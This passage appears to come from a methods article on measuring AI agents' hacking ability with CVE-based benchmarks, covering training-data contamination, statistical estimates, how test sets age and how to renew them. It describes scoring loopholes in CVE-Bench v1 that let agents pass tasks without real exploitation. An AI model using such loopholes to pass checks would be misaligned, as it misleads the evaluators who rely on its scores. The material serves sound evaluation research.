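| Model A, cutoff June 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model B, cutoff December 2025 | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| B's lead over A | 5 points | 18 points | |

Both models could have seen the first-half tasks in training, but only B could have seen the second-half ones. B's score still falls by 7 points, which suggests that the newer tasks are harder. A's score falls by 20 points. If A would also have lost 7 points even if it had seen the newer tasks, the other 13 points are the estimated effect of exposure.

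Let *h* be the number of points lost because the newer tasks are harder, and *e* the number gained from exposure. A loses both, so its score falls by *h* + *e*. B has had exposure to both groups of tasks, so its score falls by only *h*. Subtracting B's fall from A's leaves *e*, which is 20 − 7 = 13 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Both models need the same agent program, budget and number of attempts. In Luo and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42% of the flaws with Terminus-2 but only 28% with Claude Code. That 14-point gap is larger than the effect in this example.

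The estimate combines four scores, so it is noisier than a single score. But since both models attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them task by task, which removes some of the noise. Suppose each half has 100 tasks and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, meaning they tend to succeed on the same tasks. The standard error is then about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.5 to 26.5. Detecting an effect of 13 points with 80% power would take about 220 tasks in each half, or about 440 if the two models' results were uncorrelated.

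The 13-point difference also combines the effects of everything B may have learned from the extra six months of data, including solutions, descriptions of vulnerabilities and recent versions of the software. To find out how much comes from knowing about the vulnerabilities, the tester can repeat the comparison with a full description of the vulnerability in every task. If the difference drops to 4 points, remembering which flaw to look for probably accounted for most of the original 13.

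### When the two-model estimate goes wrong

The method assumes that, with the same exposure, both models' scores would have fallen by the same amount. That may not be true if one model is much stronger. Suppose B had scored 95% on the old tasks and 90% on the new ones, while A scored 60% and 45%. A lost 10 points more than B, which suggests an effect of exposure, but B's odds of success fell by more (53%, compared with 45% for A). The tester should choose models with similar scores and check that the conclusion holds for both points and odds.

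The models may also have different strengths. If the second half of the year has more web flaws and B is especially good at those, its score will drop less than A's even if it has memorised nothing. Comparing the models on each type of flaw separately can reveal this.

B may have an advantage on the older tasks too, because its training data includes another six months of articles and exploits about flaws from the first half of 2025. If this added 5 points to B's score on those tasks, the true effect of exposure to the newer ones would be 18 points instead of 13. B's training data may also contain little about flaws from just before its cutoff, which would make that effect smaller.

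A third model can help if its cutoff is before January 2025. All the tasks are new to it, so the drop in its score from the earlier tasks to the later ones measures the change in difficulty. LiveCodeBench used GPT-4 Turbo this way. However, an older model may be too weak to solve many of the tasks. Using several models from each period makes the result depend less on any one model's quirks.

The estimate will be too small if A's developer used security tasks from the second half of 2025 in post-training, because A will have seen some of the tasks that are supposed to be new to it. Starting the newer group after A's release avoids this but leaves fewer tasks.

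### Testing a false cutoff

The tester can check the method by pretending that A's cutoff was at the end of March 2025. Both models could have seen the tasks on either side of this date, so the same calculation should give a result close to zero.

In the invented example, suppose A scores 61% on tasks from January to March and 59% on tasks from April to June, while B scores 66% and 64%. Both fall by 2 points, so the false cutoff has no effect, as expected. If A instead fell 12 points, from 66% to 54%, and B fell 4, from 67% to 63%, the calculation would give the false cutoff an effect of 8 points. A's scores would then have been falling faster than B's before A's real cutoff, and the tester could not attribute all 13 points to exposure.

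A may have seen little data from the last few weeks before its cutoff, which could produce a small false effect, so it is safer to leave those weeks out. The check also uses few tasks. With 50 in each quarter, the standard error is about 10 points, so a false effect of 8 points could easily be due to chance, and a result near zero is only mildly reassuring.

Tasks from 2026 provide another check, because they are new to both models. B led by 5 points on tasks both could have seen and by 18 on tasks only B could have seen. If exposure caused the larger lead, B's lead should shrink to about 5 points on the 2026 tasks. If it stays near 18, B is probably just better at recent kinds of hacking task.

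## How a test set ages and how to renew it

A task is new to a model if it dates from after the model's training cutoff. As models with later cutoffs are released, tasks in a fixed test set move from the "after" group to the "before" group, until the "after" group is empty. A tester can predict roughly when that will happen and how many new tasks are needed to prevent it.

### The clean share

The clean share is the fraction of a test's tasks that are still post-cutoff for a given model:

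clean share = (tasks whose earliest public date is after the cutoff) / (all tasks)

If the dates are spread evenly from a start date S to an end date E, a cutoff C between them leaves a clean share of (E − C)/(E − S). The share is 1 for any cutoff before S and 0 for any cutoff after E.

LiveCVEBench's 190 tasks come from CVEs published between May and December 2025. If they are spread evenly, about 95 are newer than the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of August, such as GPT-5.4. The true count is slightly lower, because some of those flaws had a public fix before September. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, none of the tasks are newer than the training data.

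The number of clean tasks matters more than the share, since the number determines how precise a score can be. Suppose a tester adds *r* tasks a month, takes *b* months to build each one, and tests a model *g* months after the dividing line for that model. The number of clean tasks is then *r*(*g* − *b*), so keeping *n* of them requires

*r* = *n* / (*g* − *b*)

For example, a tester might draw the line at the model's release, run the test two months later and need half a month to build a task. To have 100 clean tasks, the tester would then need 67 new ones a month. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would require about 390 clean tasks, or 260 new ones a month. LiveCVEBench averages about 24 tasks for each month it covers, which would give 36 clean ones. At 5 to 24 hours per task, building 67 a month by hand would take at least two people working full time, and possibly ten.

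Waiting longer helps, but the next model may be released first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. Starting the "after" group earlier also helps. Under the looser rule, which adds a two-month margin to the training cutoff, Fable 5's group starts around the end of March 2026 instead of 10 June. The tester in the example would then need only about 26 tasks a month to reach 100.

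If a set keeps all its old tasks, its clean share will fall even if the tester maintains this pace. With 24 tasks added each month and 36 clean at any time, the share is 12.5% after one year and about 4% after three. This does no harm if the tester reports results on the clean tasks separately, but if the leaderboard shows only the overall score, old tasks will soon account for nearly all of it.

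A test set ages in steps, as new models arrive with later training cutoffs. A task that is new to one Claude model with a June 2026 cutoff is probably new to the others with that cutoff, but the move from a January cutoff to a June one removed five months of tasks at once.

### Sets with few new tasks from the start

Many test sets are already old when they appear. KEX-bench, the kernel exploit test that Jang and colleagues published in September 2026, has 40 CVEs, and only three of them are newer than the stated training cutoff of any model tested. For five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only one CVE (2.5%) is newer than the cutoff. It is a Windows flaw that no agent exploited without a reference exploit, so in that setting each of the five models scores 0 out of 1 on post-cutoff CVEs.

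CheckerBench, published in October 2026, is larger but no newer. Its 300 tasks come from CVEs published between June 2010 and 26 June 2026. Of the seven models it tested, only two came out before the last of these CVEs. Three CVEs are newer than Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, and one is newer than GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. The other five models came out in July and August.

Even the count of three new tasks for Opus 4.8 is too high. One of them is a flaw in the programming library cilium/ebpf. Its CVE entry appeared on 3 June, but the project had publicly merged the fix on 27 May, the day before the model's release. At most two of the 300 tasks are new if each is dated by when it first became public.

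He and colleagues have too few tasks that are new to all seven models to compare the models on them. Both tests still measure something useful, but neither can show how well current models do on unseen vulnerabilities. A set built from well-documented flaws will usually be older than the newest models.

### CVE-Bench from 2024 to 2026

*CVE-Bench* has been in use long enough to show a full cycle of aging and renewal. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built it from 40 critical flaws in free web applications, all from CVE entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. An agent can attempt each task in the one-day setting, where it gets the published description of the flaw, or in the zero-day setting, where it has to find the flaw itself.

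The first scores were low. With the description and five attempts per task, an agent designed for Cybench solved 2.5% of the tasks, and the best team of agents solved 13%.

A window of only 45 days makes a set go out of date all at once. It is fully new to a model whose training data ends in April 2024 and fully old to one whose data ends in late June. These are the cutoffs that researchers have recorded for some of the models mentioned so far:

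| Model | Stated cutoff | CVE-Bench entries published after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0, counting from the end of the month |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | September 2024 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | 0 |

DeepSeek-v3 came out in 2024, so the set was already old for at least one leading model before the CVE-Bench paper appeared.

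*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes flaws in the first version's scoring. In three tasks, the agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server directly. In nine others, it could pass by inserting a delay command into a part of a database query that never ran. Correcting the second flaw lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. This can't be a drop of 32.5 percentage points in the overall score, because the nine affected tasks make up only 22.5% of the set.

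The new version also generates fresh secret strings instead of storing them in the code, in case a future model is trained on that code. A model then can't submit a secret it remembers, but it could still remember the vulnerability.

OpenAI adopted CVE-Bench after its tasks had aged. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists it as one of three hacking evaluations. CVE-Bench is meant to measure how consistently a model can attack web applications. Three months later, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, up from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

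OpenAI used version 1.0, which had the faulty scoring, and ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each. The 3-point improvement therefore amounts to about three runs out of 102. It may still have mattered, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three evaluations, and GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution, without claiming definitive evidence.

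### Why contamination can't explain the whole rise

Scores rose from about 10% to 90% as the tasks went from new to old. Contamination could explain the rise, but so could the changes in the model, the agent program, the scoring and the number of attempts. Other results on the same tasks help to separate these influences.

*CyberEvolver*, a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions after failing, tested four open-weight models on CVE-Bench 2.1. All four were released more than a year after the benchmark's window closed, so their training data probably includes many of its CVEs. Yet a plain agent solved only 13% to 18% of the tasks in one zero-day attempt.

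*CyberEvolver* also shows that supplying the CVE description raised the four models' scores by 2 to 8 points on a single attempt, and by 12.5 to 17.5 points when one success in 16 attempts was enough. A model that remembered only the description from training would presumably gain about as much, while one that remembered a working exploit could gain far more.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o agents the type of weakness, its location in the code and the source code itself, which is closer to having a good memory of the flaw. The success rate rose from 10% to 30%, which still left most of the tasks unsolved.

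| Agent and model | Version | Help given | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team of agents in the original study | First | CVE description | 5 | 13% |
| AXE without code or location, GPT-4o | Not stated | None | 5 | 10% |
| AXE, GPT-4o | Not stated | Weakness type, location and code | 5 | 30% |
| Plain agent, Kimi K2.5 | 2.1 | None | 1 | 18% |
| CyberEvolver, Kimi K2.5 | 2.1 | None | Up to 16 | 37.5% |
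| OpenAI's agent, GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0, 34 tasks | None | 1 | 90% |

So most of the difference between the early scores and 90% probably comes from greater skill, and the rest from the agent program and the lenient scoring. OpenAI's set-up was in some ways harder than the original, since the model got only one attempt and no description or source code. *Model Evaluation*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found that GPT-5.3-Codex also did well on other tasks, scoring 86% on short network security tasks and 72% on vulnerability research and exploitation.

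None of this shows that contamination was small. A skilled model can make better use of a partly memorized exploit than a weak one can, so the weaker models' low scores don't set an upper limit on how much GPT-5.3-Codex gained from contamination. To measure that gain, someone would have to run GPT-5.3-Codex on the corrected version and on newer web vulnerabilities chosen by the same rules.

### Testing an older model to keep the tasks new

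Sajadi and colleagues chose GPT-4o because its training cutoff is seven months before the earliest CVE in the set, so in 2026 they could still treat all 40 tasks as new. They also blocked internet access. They criticise an earlier study, PenForge, for testing a newer model on the same tasks and letting it search the web.

This keeps a set usable with little effort, and the number of tasks newer than an old model's training data keeps growing. The researchers added a trial on Letta, a platform for AI agents, using a flaw with a 2025 CVE number. AXE confirmed the flaw and found a second one that nobody had publicly reported.

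The choice suits the researchers' question of whether giving an agent the location of a suspected flaw helps it build an exploit. Every version of the agent used the same model and attempted the same tasks, so the researchers could compare the versions directly and see which results changed. With the extra information, AXE solved 12 tasks, including all 4 that it solved without it. If the information made no difference, it would be very unlikely for all 8 changed results to be improvements (p = 0.008). The advantage of several specialised agents over a single one is less certain, at 12 tasks against 7 (p = 0.06).

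Tests on older models don't measure current ability. A 30% success rate with GPT-4o is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a 2026 model. Improvements found with an older model may not carry over either. A model that already solves 90% of the tasks unaided has little room to gain from being told where to look, and it may not need separate agents to plan and carry out an attack.

A company may also retire an old model before anyone repeats the study, so an open-weight model is safer for this purpose.

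### Keeping a set up to date

Testing current models requires renewing the tasks. There are several ways to do this, and most work better together.

**Publishing a date with every task** takes almost no effort and lets anyone work out what share of the tasks is newer than a model's training data, even for a model that doesn't exist yet. He et al. keep a file that lists each CVE's publication date separately from any earlier public event, with links and checksums for the records. For 48 tasks, an earlier event appears in the CVE record itself. If they can't establish when a task's information became public, they leave the task unclassified.

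**Give each model its own clean subset.** In JavaVulBench, the Java detection test, Szolnoki and Antal mark which tasks are newer than each model's cutoff and expect users to report scores on both the full set and the clean part. The main date-based split contains 12,139 Java methods:

| Model | Cutoff | Clean tasks | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 10,623 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 8,259 | 68% |
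| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 6,840 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 4,945 | 41% |

The drawback is that every model gets a different test. If the most recent flaws are harder, Claude Sonnet 4 will look worse than GPT-4o for that reason alone. To rank the models, a tester should use only the 4,945 tasks that are new to all of them.

**A rolling window keeps the headline score current.** The score covers only tasks from, say, the last six months, so it jumps around if few new tasks arrive. He et al. plan to start with half-year windows and merge neighbouring ones until each has at least 20 different CVEs, without letting a window cross a model's release date. Twenty CVEs still give only a rough estimate. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

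**Keeping some tasks private** protects the tester's own exploits and instructions. A task based on a CVE still ages because the vulnerability is public, so this method works best for flaws the testers wrote themselves. Even then, running the test through a company's service shows the tasks to that company, so the tester needs an agreement that the company won't train on them.

A withheld batch can also help show whether a model has learned from the published tasks. Suppose a tester builds 800 tasks, publishes a random half and keeps the rest. The halves have the same mix of dates and difficulty, so if a later model does much better on the published half, it has probably learned from those tasks. This separates the effect of publishing the test from the effect of publishing the CVEs, which a comparison of old and new tasks can't do.

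### Comparing models tested on different batches

Scores from different years can't be compared once the tasks change. The simplest solution is to run the older model again on the new batch. Tasks that are new to the latest model are also new to any model with an earlier cutoff, so the comparison is fair to both. Running the newer model on the old batch would be unfair, because its training data may include those tasks.

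Here is an invented example with 100 tasks in each batch:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, the older one | 60% | 45% |
| Model B, the newer one | Possibly seen in training | 58% |

On batch 2, model B scores 58% and model A scores 45%, so B is 13 points ahead. A scored 60% on the earlier batch, so the new tasks are harder, and comparing that score with B's 58% would make B look slightly worse. If the two models tend to solve the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of B's lead is about 5 points and its 95% interval is roughly 3 to 23 points.

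A tester who wants to continue a graph of past scores can also estimate what B would have scored on batch 1 without having seen it. The safest way is to work with odds, so that the result can't exceed 100%:

1. A's odds of success were 60/40 = 1.50 on batch 1 and 45/55 = 0.82 on batch 2, so batch 1 was easier by a factor of 1.83.
2. B's odds on batch 2 were 58/42 = 1.38.
3. Multiplying by 1.83 gives odds of 2.53 on batch 1, which is a success rate of about 72%.

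This estimate is less reliable than the direct comparison because it also depends on A's score on batch 1. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the true figure could easily be from the high 50s to the mid-80s. The estimate also assumes that the batches differ in difficulty by the same factor for both models. Re-running two or three older models would show whether that assumption is reasonable.

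If A is no longer available by batch 5, the tester has to compare it with later models indirectly, A with B on one batch, B with C on the next, and so on. Each comparison adds error. If each has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error after four comparisons is about 10 points. It is therefore worth running one open-weight model on every batch as a permanent reference.

The other approach is to put some of the same tasks in both batches, so that neither model has to run twice. Suppose 30 tasks appear in both, and A solves 18 of them and B solves 24. B then leads by 20 percentage points on those tasks, with a standard error of about 8 points.

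But the shared tasks must be new to both models, and tasks from an older batch usually aren't. Older tasks still work if the tester has kept them private from the start, if they contain flaws that nobody has published, or if the models have the same training cutoff. Otherwise B's lead may come partly from memorization. Re-running A is better whenever it's possible.

The scoring has to stay the same when a test set is renewed. CVE-Bench's scores fell when its scoring changed, even though the models were the same, so if the scoring does change, the old models need to be re-run too.

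### When to retire tasks

A tester should write the rules for retiring tasks before seeing the scores. If they drop whichever tasks the newest model happens to solve, its score on the rest will fall for no good reason. These rules would cover most cases, though the numbers are judgements:

- Stop using a batch for a model's headline score when fewer than 100 of its tasks are new to that model. With 100, the margin of error at a 50% success rate is about 10 points either way.
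- Stop using it to compare the strongest models when they solve more than about 90% of it, even if every task is still new.
- If a task turns out to be faulty, remove it for every model, recalculate the past scores and give the set a new version number.
- Keep the retired tasks. They can serve as the "before" group in a later comparison, reveal whether an update has made a model worse, and still separate smaller models.

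The second rule may apply before the first. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists hunts for bugs left out of the training data among the older tests that leading models now outpace. The co-founder of Armadin, a security company, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

In July 2025, OpenAI rebuilt its set of competition challenges, adding more recent ones and removing those that were trivial or didn't test meaningful skills. By the GPT-5.3-Codex report, it was publishing results only for the professional-level challenges.

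### What evaluators use when the dated tasks run out

One option is to make the old tasks harder to recognise. He et al. renamed identifying parts of the code in 100 CheckerBench tasks without changing how the code worked. Claude Opus 4.8 could name the right CVE for 10% of the tasks before the change and 1% after, but its success rate on the tasks fell only from 42% to 39%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could name the right CVE for 8% before and 1% after, and its success rate fell from 54% to 52%.

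This suggests that recognising the flaw helped little, but each condition had only one run per task, and drops of two or three tasks could easily be chance. The agents were also given the official fix, so they had less need to remember anything. An exploitation test without the fix might give a different result.

Another option is to have the model look for flaws that nobody has published. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does this with real phones, routers, databases and other software, keeping their usual defences where possible. Irregular gives the model a goal, such as reading a file that an ordinary app shouldn't be able to reach, without planting a flaw or telling the model where to look. It also hides a string that the model can obtain only by succeeding.

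The test rules out a memorised solution and also covers more of what an attacker does, since the model has to choose a target within the system, find a flaw and turn it into an attack. In one trial, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular is reporting the new vulnerabilities to the companies affected.

Difficulty is harder to judge than in a test made from known flaws, because a model that fails may lack the skill or there may be no usable flaw to find. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from factors such as the programming language, the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code. It then checks the estimate against the models' results.

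It also records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone and gives the model access only through the browser, which has no legitimate way to see what is installed. If the app's name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed one of the phone's defences, even if it never reaches the goal.

These tests age too, sometimes faster than tests with a fixed set of known flaws. Once a company publishes a vulnerability that a model found, the same task becomes easier, because other models can learn about the flaw or look it up. So Irregular saves a dated snapshot of each version of the test, and compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. It doesn't compare a run in June with one in September, even on identical software, because people may have learned more about that software in the meantime.

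That rule makes following progress over time expensive, since every comparison means running the older models again alongside the new one. Outsiders also can't repeat a test that depends on undisclosed flaws and racks of physical devices. A public set of dated CVEs is easier to check, so it remains useful as long as someone keeps adding to it.
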